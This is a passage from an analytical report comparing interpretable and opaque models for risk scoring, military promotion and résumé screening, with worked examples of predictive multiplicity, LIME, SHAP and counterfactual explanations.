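Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The CORELS algorithm searched data from Broward County, Florida, and produced a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its false positive and false negative rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

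This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about opaque models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, according to Rudin, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The company FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition was a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model from her own team won a prize.

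Older surveys of benchmark data suggest the same. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the lost predictive power matters depends on the decision. The points table catches 87% as many real cases as the opaque model, a difference of four people who might do serious harm.

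The most informative recent comparison is from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009. An outside audit had recommended replacing it with CatBoost, an opaque method that combines many small decision trees. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compared CatBoost with a points model with whole-number weights. Both models used the same 43 inputs and were trained on data from people released in earlier years. They were tested on 1,881 releases in 2019, 29% of which were followed by a new prison term within five years.

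| | Existing score | Points model | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 17.0% | 12.1% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 5.2% | 43.0% | 46.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model predicts correctly. The existing score has the best plain accuracy only because most people stay out of prison and it predicts that nearly everyone will.

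Singh and Castillo conclude that their results undermine the case for the more complex model. The 0.7-point gap in balanced accuracy supports that, but the error rates differ more than this gap suggests. The points model missed roughly 27 more reoffenders than CatBoost and wrongly flagged about 48 fewer people. CatBoost flagged around 75 more people in total, so it caught some of the additional reoffenders just by flagging more people. The published figures don't show which model would catch more reoffenders if both flagged the same number of people.

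The points model was also fairer between groups. Its largest gap in false alarm rates between any two groups was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for CatBoost. A prison service could reasonably care more about that difference than about losing 0.7 percentage points of balanced accuracy.

Interpretable models can also take more time and testing to build. Singh and Castillo gave their solver four hours for each of ten runs, and it never proved that it had found the best points model, although most of the improvement came in the first half hour. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, also found that methods that explicitly search for small models take significantly longer to train. The ranking of methods was fairly predictable for tasks that predict a quantity, such as a price, with additive models called explainable boosting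 machines near the top. It was less predictable for sorting people into categories, so an agency would have to try several methods.

### Where opaque models win

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate work on images and language. A points table can't take a photograph or a page of prose as input, because a single pixel or word means little alone. But she describes image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's throat with a sparrow's, and have been about as accurate as the networks they came from. A person can follow that comparison, though not every calculation behind it.

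If the agency wanted to use supervisors' written comments, it would therefore probably need an opaque model. It could limit that model to finding facts, such as whether a supervisor wrote that J had permission to open the records, and show the reviewer the sentence each fact came from. The points table would still calculate the score. If the model got a fact wrong, that would be a data error, which the reviewer could catch by reading the sentence.

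Opaque models can also be more accurate on tabular data when inputs matter mainly in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when complicated interactions dominate, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly for small datasets. If debt were a warning sign only among people who had also travelled secretly and handed in their notice, the agency's table could not express that, but a small decision tree could.

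The newest opaque candidates are tabular foundation models, which developers train on many tables and then apply to new ones. The FICO competition predates them, and Singh and Castillo did not include one, so the agency should include one in its own test. They might also help developers build interpretable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using foundation models to choose which interactions an additive model should contain.

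### Two good models, two answers about J

The Rashomon effect is less welcome to the people being scored. Suppose a second points table gives 2 points for debt, 3 for records access, and more for travel and infractions, and it also catches 26 real cases with 300 flags. J would score 5 on it, and nobody would open J's file. Because the two tables are equally accurate, the agency couldn't use accuracy to justify its choice to J.

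Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of how often this happens. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one model in the Rashomon set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the organisation switched to one other model in the set. In arrest data on 5,380 people whom COMPAS had scored, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17% when models in the set could have up to one percentage point more error than the best linear model. Across eight criminal justice datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

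The choice of model can affect one racial group more than another. In the data on violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans had predictions that depended on that choice, compared with 37.2% of white people.

Noise also gives equally good models more room to differ, so they can differ most on the same noisy problems where a simple model is likely to do well. When two models give opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they differ on can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues write this limit as 2R + ε, where R is the error rate of the best model and ε is how much higher the other model's error rate may be. If ε is one percentage point, the limit is about 66% for the arrest data, where R was 32.7%, and would be 7% if R were 3%.

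For J's agency, that limit still allows the two models to flag almost entirely different people. The points table is wrong about 288 people (14 missed cases and 274 false alarms) and the opaque model about 280, so they can differ on at most 568 people, or 2.8% of staff. Each model flags 300 people, and in the extreme case the two lists would have only 16 names in common, all of them real cases.

Models usually disagree much less than the limit allows. Singh and Castillo collected 78 points-based models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and two models picked at random agreed about 91% of the time. The models' weights varied a lot, but their predictions differed mainly for people near the threshold, such as J. These figures may understate the disagreement, because the 78 models are only a sample of the possible ones.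 In the arrest data, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of only 10% among models from ordinary software, but 44% when they searched all linear models.

It is not obvious that J has been wronged. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats Black and colleagues' warning of a "crisis of justifiability" when a lender's model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, cites Creel and Hellman's contrary view that an isolated arbitrary decision is not inherently a moral problem unless some other right requires it not to be arbitrary. Grant and colleagues argue that people in positions comparable to J's are owed due consideration. If J is owed it too, that seems to be such a right. A flag that depends on an arbitrary choice of weights may be an acceptable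 reason to open J's file, but it is a poor reason to suspend J.

Whether the arbitrariness reaches the final decision depends on the reviewer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in selective college admissions, points out that researchers had generally measured differences between models without testing whether those differences affected human decisions.

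Singh and Castillo suggest settling doubtful cases in the person's favour by using the lowest score that any of the good models gives. In Catalonia this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. They defend this because the score can lead to harsher treatment and the law itself treats it as uncertain. A clearance agency may not be willing to miss that many. It could instead tell the reviewer that J's flag depends on which of several equally good tables the agency uses, so that the reviewer gives the flag less weight.

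None of this favours the opaque model, which also has alternatives that perform about as well but are harder to find. Programs can list every good small decision tree for some datasets. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that computing the exact set of good models (the Rashomon set) is generally intractable for neural networks, so researchers settle for whatever good models their own training runs produce.

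People can learn only so much about the world from a readable model. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) cites work by Bohlen, Kruschel and their colleagues showing that additive models with similar accuracy can display very different curves. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, adds that the same additive model can sometimes be written in several ways. For example, if two inputs always rise and fall together, part of one curve can be moved to the other without changing any prediction.

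### Running the comparison

The agency can't rely on studies of prisoners and borrowers to determine how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model. It has to test that model and the alternative on its own records, and small choices in how it designs the test can determine the result.

1. Split the records by date. Both models learn from the same earlier years, and the agency compares them on a later year that neither has seen.
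2. Give each side a fair chance. The interpretable candidates should include an optimised points table, a small tree and an additive model, and the opaque ones should include boosted trees and a tabular foundation model. The agency picks the best of each from the earlier years only, because choosing on the test year would reward luck.
3. Compare them at the number of flags the reviewers can handle. Here that means counting the real cases among each model's 300 flags.
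4. Put a confidence interval around the difference.
5. Repeat the count on another year before switching, and every year afterwards.

The third step matters because the usual summary figures don't show what the agency cares about. The points table is right about 98.56% of staff and the opaque model is right about 98.60%, but both are less accurate than a model that flags nobody, which is right about 99.8%.

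J's table has only 14 possible totals, from 0 to 13, so the agency can't make it flag any number it likes. To match the number of flags, it is easier to count the table's flags first and then set the opaque model's threshold to produce the same number.

The interval is likely to be wide. Suppose both models catch the same 24 real cases, the table alone catches 2 more, and the opaque model alone catches 6. The difference is 4, with a 95% margin of roughly 1.96 × √(6 + 2 − 4²/40), or 5.4, so the opaque model might catch anywhere from one fewer case a year than the table to nine more. Three years with the same pattern would narrow this to between about one and seven more. Adding more innocent staff to the test would not help, because the number of cases each model catches depends only on the real cases.

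Testing on a later year also guards against overfitting to old records. In Catalonia, CatBoost's balanced accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than the points-based model's on the training data, and 0.7 percentage points higher on the 2019 releases.

A subtler bias comes from how the agency learns which cases are real. If it has used the points table for years, it has investigated the people the table flagged and mostly left the others alone. It will have confirmed more of the cases that the table catches, and the extra cases that the opaque model finds may be recorded as innocent staff. Investigating a random sample of unflagged staff would hardly help, because the 14 missed cases are spread among 19,700 people, about one in 1,400. It would be better to investigate everyone either model flagged, at most 584 people, without telling the investigators which model flagged whom. That is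 nearly two years' work for the reviewers, so the agency would need extra staff for the trial.

Rudin has proposed two rules that would make such comparisons routine. The stricter rule would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

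The stricter rule needs a definition of "equally well", and when cases are rare, much depends on who has the burden of proof. After one year the vendor could not show that its model was better than the table, and the agency could not show that the table was as good. For J's agency it seems right to make the vendor prove that its opaque model is better, because the agency would also have to explain that model to J and test the explanations, which the table doesn't require.

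### Counting the reviewers

Flagging a real case does not help the agency if the reviewer looks at the file and closes it. The comparison so far has counted such a flag as a success.

Only 26 of the table's 300 flags (8.7%) and 30 of the opaque model's 300 (10%) are real cases. With either one, about nine in ten of the people reviewers examine are innocent, so reviewers have to dismiss most flags and will sometimes dismiss a real case.

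Suppose they keep 92% of the real cases that the table finds, or about 24 of 26. To match that, they would have to keep 80% of the opaque model's 30. If they keep 92% of those as well, the opaque model yields nearly four more cases than the table. If they keep 75%, it yields 22 or 23, fewer than the table, although it was the more accurate model on paper.

A drop like that is plausible, though the agency shouldn't assume it. When the table flags J, the reviewer knows to check a debt and access records, but when an opaque model flags someone because of a weak pattern across 200 inputs, the reviewer may find nothing obviously wrong and close the file. A good explanation might prevent that, but the agency would need an experiment with reviewers to find out.

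Such an experiment needs more files than an agency might expect. If reviewers kept 24 of 30 real cases in a trial, the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%, so the trial wouldn't show whether it is above 80%. Ten reviewers judging 30 real cases each would give a much better estimate, though not as good as one from 300 separate cases.

The trial must mix real cases with innocent people, as the agency's practice files do. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold 10% of the table's 274 false alarms and 15% of the opaque model's 270, perhaps because they defer to a score they can't check. If they also uphold 83% of the real cases the opaque model finds, the agency ends up with one more real case a year than with the table, and about 13 more innocent employees under suspicion.

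## Interpretable and opaque models in promotion and selection

J's agency might be able to score supervisors' written comments without an opaque model. RAND tested interpretable and opaque models on the written performance reports of US Air Force officers, and the interpretable models predicted the boards' decisions about as well as the opaque ones.

### Key terms in Air Force reports

RAND began with a prototype, described in *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (Schulker, Lim and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained standard machine-learning algorithms on performance narratives labeled to show which ones described the best officers. Schulker told Federal News Network that the goal was a model that would score a record as a human judge would when considering the officer for promotion or a developmental assignment.

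The Personnel Records Scoring System (PReSS) followed in 2024. It uses the text of performance reports to predict which officers the boards will promote to O-5 (lieutenant colonel) and O-6 (colonel), and what scores another board will give to candidates for developmental education, the Air Force's mid-career schooling. Schulker and colleagues describe a method that the Air Force's own analysts could apply quickly. It splits the text into terms, notes which terms each record contains, and fits a model to the boards' past decisions. The linear version works like J's points table, with one entry for each term. With invented weights of 1.2 for "joint staff", 0.9 for "top 10%" and −0.7 for "steady", an officer whose record contains all three terms gets 1.4 points from them.

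A full model might have thousands of terms, so it would fail Lipton's test of whether a person can step through every calculation. But each record contains only some of those terms, and a board member can check how they add up.

The method ignores most grammar. If it counts only single words, it can't distinguish "ready for joint staff" from "not ready for joint staff". Schulker and colleagues think it works because the language of the reports is so constrained. Schulker said in the interview that the Air Force tightly regulates what raters may write, and that older officers teach younger ones which phrases to reserve for top performers. The strongest signals come in the "push" statement, which recommends the officer's next job, and the word "joint" appeared throughout the list of terms associated with high scores. Most employers' appraisals are much less uniform, so J's agency shouldn't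 expect the same result from its supervisors' comments without testing the method on them.

Simple models can also do well on freer writing. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) tested several models on college admissions essays and found that a linear regression on the essays' topics performed well. Its results were also easy to explain to people without technical training, such as the finding that students who wrote about debate tended to have higher SAT scores. The study says that another model might have done better.

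PReSS is meant to give its explanations to the people who review records. Schulker and colleagues propose a summary report that highlights the most significant statements in an officer's record and the statements that count against the officer. Because the model is linear, such a summary can be exactly faithful to it, but it could still leave out what matters most. If top performers nearly always get a recommendation for a joint post, the lack of one may be the most damaging fact about an officer, and a report that only highlights sentences in the record would not show it. A better summary would also list the valuable terms that the record lacks.

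RAND found that the model's key phrases match statements that expert raters recognise. This makes the explanations plausible, but it doesn't show that a board decides better with the summary than without it. An experiment could test this by comparing boards that read the same records with and without summaries, including some records whose summaries omit something important.

*Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) extended the system to senior enlisted personnel and added structured data from the Air Force's personnel database. Either source alone could predict career outcomes, but the best models used both. Some inputs mattered throughout a career and others became more or less relevant with seniority, so an explanation that is right for a junior sergeant could mislead a senior one. Hyde and colleagues report higher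 accuracy on stricter measures and more insight into the reasons for each prediction. They recommend putting the system into use for field-grade officers (majors to colonels) and senior enlisted personnel, and exploring whether it could give automated feedback to the people it scores.

That last use would need a different explanation. A board member can use "no joint recommendation", but an officer needs to know how to earn one, and the model captures only a past association between that phrase and promotion. The 2021 prototype study warned that concerns about explainability, fairness and privacy are greatest when a system's output would alter officers' careers.

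### The Army's random forest

The Army has used a model in a real selection. To choose battalion commanders, it had senior officers spend up to eight weeks reading files and ranking candidates, then invited the strongest to a separate assessment programme. In 2023 an algorithm called AutoCSL produced the invitation list in less than 18 hours, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations*.

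AutoCSL uses the senior rater's comments from each evaluation and the performance categories chosen by the senior rater and the rater. The categories are very informative because a senior rater can put no more than 49% of officers in the top one. The Army trained the model on about 300,000 past evaluations. It chose a random forest, which the development team described as explainable and about as accurate as more complex models.

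The Army's description makes sense as a comparison with systems like ChatGPT, but Breiman gave this kind of model an F for interpretability, and it is opaque by this report's definition. Looking "under the hood", as the developers put it, means getting a post-hoc explanation. Given RAND's results, a linear model using key terms and the two category choices would have been worth including in the comparison.

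The model scored 96.4% of evaluations within half a point of a human score. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often two human reviewers come within half a point of each other and how widely the scores vary. If 90% of human scores lay within half a point of the average, a program that gave every evaluation the average score would reach 90% on the same measure.

Senior leaders received the explanations, and Major Tom Malejko, who led the technical work, said that seeing why the algorithm had picked someone helped win their support. This is evidence that the explanations increased trust, but misleading explanations also increased trust in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment. A better test would have been to give the leaders some wrong scores and see whether the explanations helped them notice the errors.

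On the morning after the run, the Army's branches (career fields such as infantry or intelligence) reviewed the list, and leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions. The review gives an overlooked officer a second chance, but mostly if a leader already knows how good the officer is. The small number of changes could mean that the list was good, that the leaders deferred to it, or that a morning was too short to find the mistakes.

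Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process* reports a higher number. Major General Hope Rampy, who commands Army Human Resources Command, said that one year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers because evaluation reports in certain branches were worded differently. The Army had to invite more than 30 officers whom the algorithm had missed. In a later year, the Army added only a handful.

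AutoCSL's developers kept branch, race and gender out of the training data and used them only to check for bias afterwards. If the model that missed the intelligence officers also had no data on branch, the wording of their reports acted as a substitute for it. With a linear model, an analyst could have listed the phrases common in intelligence officers' reports and checked their weights before anyone sent invitations. With a forest, the analyst would have had to compare scores across branches and then use a separate method to find what had lowered them.

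The Army is also piloting algorithms on the files of enlisted soldiers. The system described in *Task & Purpose* does two jobs that call for different explanations. It checks whether soldiers meet fixed requirements, such as having attended a certain school, and it scores their evaluation reports. A soldier who fails the check can get a complete explanation in one sentence and can easily dispute the result with a certificate. The scoring raises the same problems as AutoCSL. The Army says people can override the computer at every step, and that it has added controls to stop the scores from depending on a soldier's branch or rank, or on the ethnic associations of a name. The Army needs further authority from Congress before it can use the approach on officer promotions.

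Screening of this kind saves time because boards no longer have to study uncompetitive files, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. The board can still reject a weak candidate the algorithm wrongly passes, because it will read the file, but it may never open the file of a strong candidate the algorithm wrongly removes. To check for such mistakes, the Army could mix a random sample of the removed files in with the others it sends the board and leave out the algorithm's scores.

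### Attributions for Navy policymakers

Women and minority officers in the Navy were less likely than white men to reach the rank of commander (O-5), and the Navy wanted an explanation of this pattern rather than of any one officer's score. In *Explaining Differences in Predicted O-5 Promotion Outcomes by Race/Ethnicity and Sex*, Lockwood, King and Augustine (2020) trained two tree-based models on the records of 45,006 officers, one to predict who would stay in the Navy and the other to predict who would reach O-5. They then used SHAP to estimate how much each input affected the predictions for six demographic groups.

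An officer's subspecialty, an additional field of expertise such as oceanography, was one of the two most important inputs to the promotion model for every group except Hispanic men. It mattered more for women and minorities than for white men. The researchers grouped the subspecialties into 23 categories and found that white men held almost all the places in about half of them. Some of the mixed fields, including regional security studies and information sciences, raised the predicted chances of promotion for women and minorities relative to white men, while nuclear engineering particularly helped white men.

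This gave Navy policymakers some useful leads to investigate. It also counted against a common assumption, because the number of dependents was no more important in predicting whether women stayed than in predicting whether white men did. But Lockwood and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations and should be used to generate hypotheses. The findings can't show whether moving more women into information sciences would get more of them promoted.

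The models did not receive race, ethnicity or sex as inputs, but Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge that other inputs could stand in for them. When white men hold nearly all the places in a subspecialty, a large attribution to that subspecialty might reflect the value of the expertise, the advantages of being a white man in the Navy, or both. SHAP can't separate these possibilities because it divides the prediction among the model's inputs. An individual officer would also learn little from the analysis, since a list of what matters on average for Hispanic men does not explain why a board passed over one of them.

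### Learning from past boards

Except for the simple eligibility checks, all of these military models were trained on earlier human decisions, so their accuracy mostly measures how well they agree with the people who made those decisions. Gelder and colleagues warn that models trained on historical outcomes may perpetuate any errors or prejudices that produced them.

In an invented example, two branches have 500 officers each, and 200 in each deserve promotion. Past boards promoted all 200 in the first branch but only 150 in the second, because they undervalued its work.

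| | Promoted, first branch | Promoted, second branch | Agreement with boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the boards | 200 | 150 | 100% |
| Model that promotes everyone who deserves it | 200 | 200 | 95% |

The better model scores lower on accuracy because it disagrees with the boards about 50 of the 1,000 officers. An organisation that chose the model with the higher score would choose the one that repeats the boards' mistake. Replacing a random forest with a points table would not help, since both would learn from the same decisions.

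Training on past decisions does remove some errors. Suppose each human score is

y = q + s + e

where q is the score that the evaluation deserves, s is an error that reviewers share, and e is the individual reviewer's own error. If a model learns from thousands of reviewers whose individual errors are unrelated to what is in the files, those errors roughly cancel out, and the model learns to predict q + s. Say that an evaluation deserves 4.5, that boards habitually take 0.3 off for that type of career, and that one harsh reviewer takes off another 0.8. The reviewer gives it 3.4 and the model gives it 4.2. The model is much fairer than that reviewer, but it keeps the boards' 0.3.

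The Army's developers examined evaluations that the model and the reviewers had scored very differently. In several cases they thought the model had been fairer, sometimes because a reviewer had been unusually harsh. Experts who recognise a model's reasons are less likely to catch an error that reviewers share, since they may well share it too. An Air Force colonel who sees that "joint" adds points will probably find that reasonable, and it may be. But if some career fields offer fewer joint posts, officers get those points partly for having had the opportunity.

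Hyde and colleagues describe PReSS as an objective benchmark for raters' decisions, but "benchmark of consistency" would be more accurate. A rater who departs from the model's prediction may be careless, or may be correcting something that earlier boards got wrong.

The model reflects the judgment of supervisors as well as boards, because supervisors wrote the evaluation reports it uses. Even a model that perfectly corrected the boards' errors would still depend on those reports. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, interviewed 19 promotion board members and 31 active-duty officers. The board members said that evaluation reports gave them enough information, but some of the officers said that misused or overused narrative could obscure where an officer needed to improve.

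The boards' shared errors are often hard to measure. In 2020 the Army removed photographs and racial data from officers' promotion files. A researcher told Task & Purpose that white captains had previously made major about 3% more often than their non-white peers, and that the gap "pretty much went to zero" afterwards. This suggests the earlier boards were biased, and that an algorithm trained on their decisions could have learned some of the bias. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. A stronger test would compare the Army's change with promotion rates over the same period in a service that kept its policy.

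An organisation could ask a new panel to rescore a sample of old files, using clearer criteria and without seeing the original scores. It could also look at how officers performed after promotion, but this would provide no direct evidence about those the boards rejected. Comparing the scores of different groups is easier but does not show why they differ. Colonel Kristin Saling, who directed the Army's work, said that the files of women and minorities were scoring lower than those of white men, and that her team did not yet know how much of this came from differences in branch and opportunity.

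An organisation that finds a shared error can adjust the model. Gelder and colleagues caution that it is mathematically impossible to close every kind of gap between groups at once, and that such corrections may be lawful in personnel decisions only in limited circumstances. Cabreros and colleagues therefore advise the Defense Department to define its equity goals more concretely. A readable model helps with this because it makes the boards' habits explicit. Boards can favour joint experience for decades without anyone deciding how much it should count, but when a model shows that it has a weight of 1.2, someone can be asked to justify that number.

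Organisations can also avoid the problem by using software for other tasks. According to MyBaseGuide, the Air Force was testing AI in 2026 on administrative preparation for promotion boards, such as assembling documents, and not on judging leadership. The software can still lose a document, but people can catch that error without deciding whether a past board was right.

### Language models reading résumés

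A large language model can score a résumé without learning from one employer's past decisions, so it need not copy the judgments of that employer's boards. Its scoring depends instead on its general training, which is harder for the employer to inspect. Crosby, Thompson and colleagues, in *Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, suggest that AI résumé screening could make hiring faster, fairer and more consistent for a department with more than 770,000 civilian employees. They base this on a literature review and interviews with six officials and experts, so the claim about fairness still needs testing on actual screening tools.

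The audits so far give reasons for caution. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models as screeners on more than 24,000 paired job postings each. Earlier research had found that older models favoured white applicants, but in this audit every model from 2024 or later either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or showed no gender gap.

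An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of last year's model after its supplier switches to a new one. Explanations of individual decisions wouldn't reveal the change either. With a gap of 3 percentage points, a screener would favour about 30 more people from one group for every 1,000 applicants in each, and each of those decisions could have a reasonable explanation. A recruiter who reads the explanations one at a time couldn't see the pattern, but an auditor could find it without them by changing the applicants' names and counting the results.

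Removing names from résumés may not be enough to hide applicants' backgrounds from a model. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested whether nine language models could work out applicants' ethnic and cultural background from 620 artificial résumés without the obvious identifying details. The models scored a perfect 1.000 when the text contained prominent cues, and they differed meaningfully only when the cues were faint. As in the Army's experience with branch wording, the text can carry information that the developers removed from the structured fields. According to the same study, some audits may measure artifacts of how they make a model choose between two candidates, so auditors should check whether a gap persists when they ask the question differently.

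*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that changing how a résumé is presented can change the screening result, even when the applicant's competence stays the same. An employer could check for this by submitting each résumé in several formats. A human reader should review any résumé whose result changes, because the employer can't give that applicant a job-related reason for the rejection.

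### Records for engineers and notes for board members

The Defense Department's ethical principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Several questions in Gelder and colleagues' checklist for machine-learning projects bear on whether a personnel model is traceable. They cover whether the organisation can establish where the data came from, why they were collected and how they were prepared for analysis. They also cover whether the process is open to inspection from the first data to the final tests, and whether somebody else could reproduce all of it.

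These questions apply to interpretable models too. A linear model's weights show that the word "joint" adds points, but only the records of how RAND built the model could show which boards' decisions it was trained on. Without the boards' dates, for example, nobody could tell whether an Army model was trained on decisions by boards that saw photographs.

Few board members would read such records, so Gelder and colleagues recommend writing documentation at two levels, one technical and one accessible to users. Lay users, they say, should be able to understand what the model does and does not consider. For AutoCSL, a note to the leaders who check the list might read:

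> This score estimates what past reviewers would have given these evaluations. It is based only on the senior rater's comments and two category ratings. It may be too low for officers whose branches use unusual wording. It does not show whether past reviewers were right.

The Army could test the note by giving leaders ten files, including two for officers whose achievements appear only in a section the model ignores, and checking whether the leaders find both.

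## Explaining an opaque model and testing the explanation

J's agency would need post-hoc explanations, as the Army did for its random forest, if it replaced its points table with the vendor's opaque model. Suppose it has done so, and that the new model gives each employee a risk between 0 and 1 and flags anyone at 0.08 or above. The agency can run the model on altered copies of J's file:

| Entries left on J's file | Risk | Flag |
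|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | No |
| Debt only | 0.05 | No |
| Records access only | 0.10 | Yes |
| Both (J's real file) | 0.25 | Yes |

The entries add 0.03 and 0.08 to J's risk separately, but 0.23 together. This table is a complete explanation for two entries, but a table for 200 yes-or-no inputs would need about 10⁶⁰ rows. Explanation methods therefore have to summarise, which always leaves something out.

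### A simple stand-in for the model: LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It builds a simple model that only has to imitate the opaque one for files similar to J's:

1. Make many altered copies of the file by removing entries at random.
2. Run the opaque model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
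4. Fit a short linear model to the weighted results and report its weights.

In symbols, LIME chooses the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, π is the set of closeness weights, L is the weighted squared gap between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on how many inputs g may use.

If all four copies of J's file count equally, the best linear approximation starts at −0.01 and adds 0.09 for the debt and 0.14 for the records access. It gives J a risk of 0.22 instead of 0.25, and gives an employee with neither entry an impossible risk of −0.01. It is off by 0.03 on every copy because it adds a fixed amount for each entry, while the two entries together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

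The weights also depend on what counts as close. If each removed entry halves how much a copy counts, the debt gets 0.11 and the records access 0.16. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the figures approach 0.15 and 0.20. The model and J's file are the same throughout, and the method gives no reason to treat any one setting as correct. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the file. They suggest measuring how well the stand-in fits and showing the user the result, which an agency should do.

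LIME is more convincing as a tool for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer can check such an explanation by removing the words and retraining the model. J's reviewer can't do anything similar, so an explanation that is only roughly right is much riskier for the reviewer to rely on.

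### Dividing up the score: SHAP

SHAP, the method behind the Navy study, comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group of players earns together. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. So φᵢ is the amount that revealing input i adds to the output, averaged over all orderings.

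J's case has only two orders. If the debt comes first, it raises the risk from 0.02 to 0.05, which is 0.03. If it comes after the records access, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.25, which is 0.15. The average is 0.09. The records access adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so it gets 0.14. Starting from 0.02, the shares add up to J's risk: 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 0.25. (With two inputs these match LIME's equally weighted figures, but with more inputs they generally don't.)

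Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of dividing the output meets three conditions: the shares and the starting value add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination. These are sensible conditions for dividing something up, but none of them guarantees that the risk would fall by 0.09 if the debt were removed.

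The starting value is also a choice. The calculation above compares J with an employee who has neither entry, whereas SHAP normally starts from the model's average output for a reference group. If the agency compared J only with indebted staff who had never opened records outside their duties, the debt would get 0 and the records access 0.20. When SHAP leaves an input out, the usual software substitutes values from the reference group as if inputs were unrelated. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years' service, and the model's outputs for them affect J's figures.

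### Searching for a change that lifts the flag

The Shapley values could easily mislead J about what to do. Clearing the debt lowers the risk by 0.15, to 0.10, which is still over the threshold. Removing the access entry lowers it by 0.20, to 0.05, which lifts the flag. But the Shapley values are only 0.09 for the debt and 0.14 for the access entry, so J could expect the risk to fall to 0.16 or 0.11 and wrongly conclude that neither change alone would lift the flag.

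A counterfactual explanation answers J's question directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that a person got a score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have got a different score if those inputs had been different and everything else had stayed the same. To find the smallest such change, they solve

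min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the real file, x′ is the altered file, y′ is the output the person wants, and d measures how far apart the files are. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. In practice, a program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest

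d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ (the median absolute deviation) is how far people's values for input k typically lie from the median. If incomes typically lie 10,000 from the median and savings 2,000, then an extra 5,000 of income counts as 0.5 and an extra 5,000 of savings as 2.5. Adding up the differences in this way also favours changing a few inputs over changing many slightly, which makes the answer easier to explain.

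This formula fails on J's file. Most staff have no unresolved debt, so the median for that entry and the typical distance from it are both 0, and the formula divides by zero. The agency would have to set its own distances, and Wachter and colleagues offer theirs only as a first choice to refine for the task. If removing any entry counted as a distance of 1, the nearest unflagged file would be J's without the records access.

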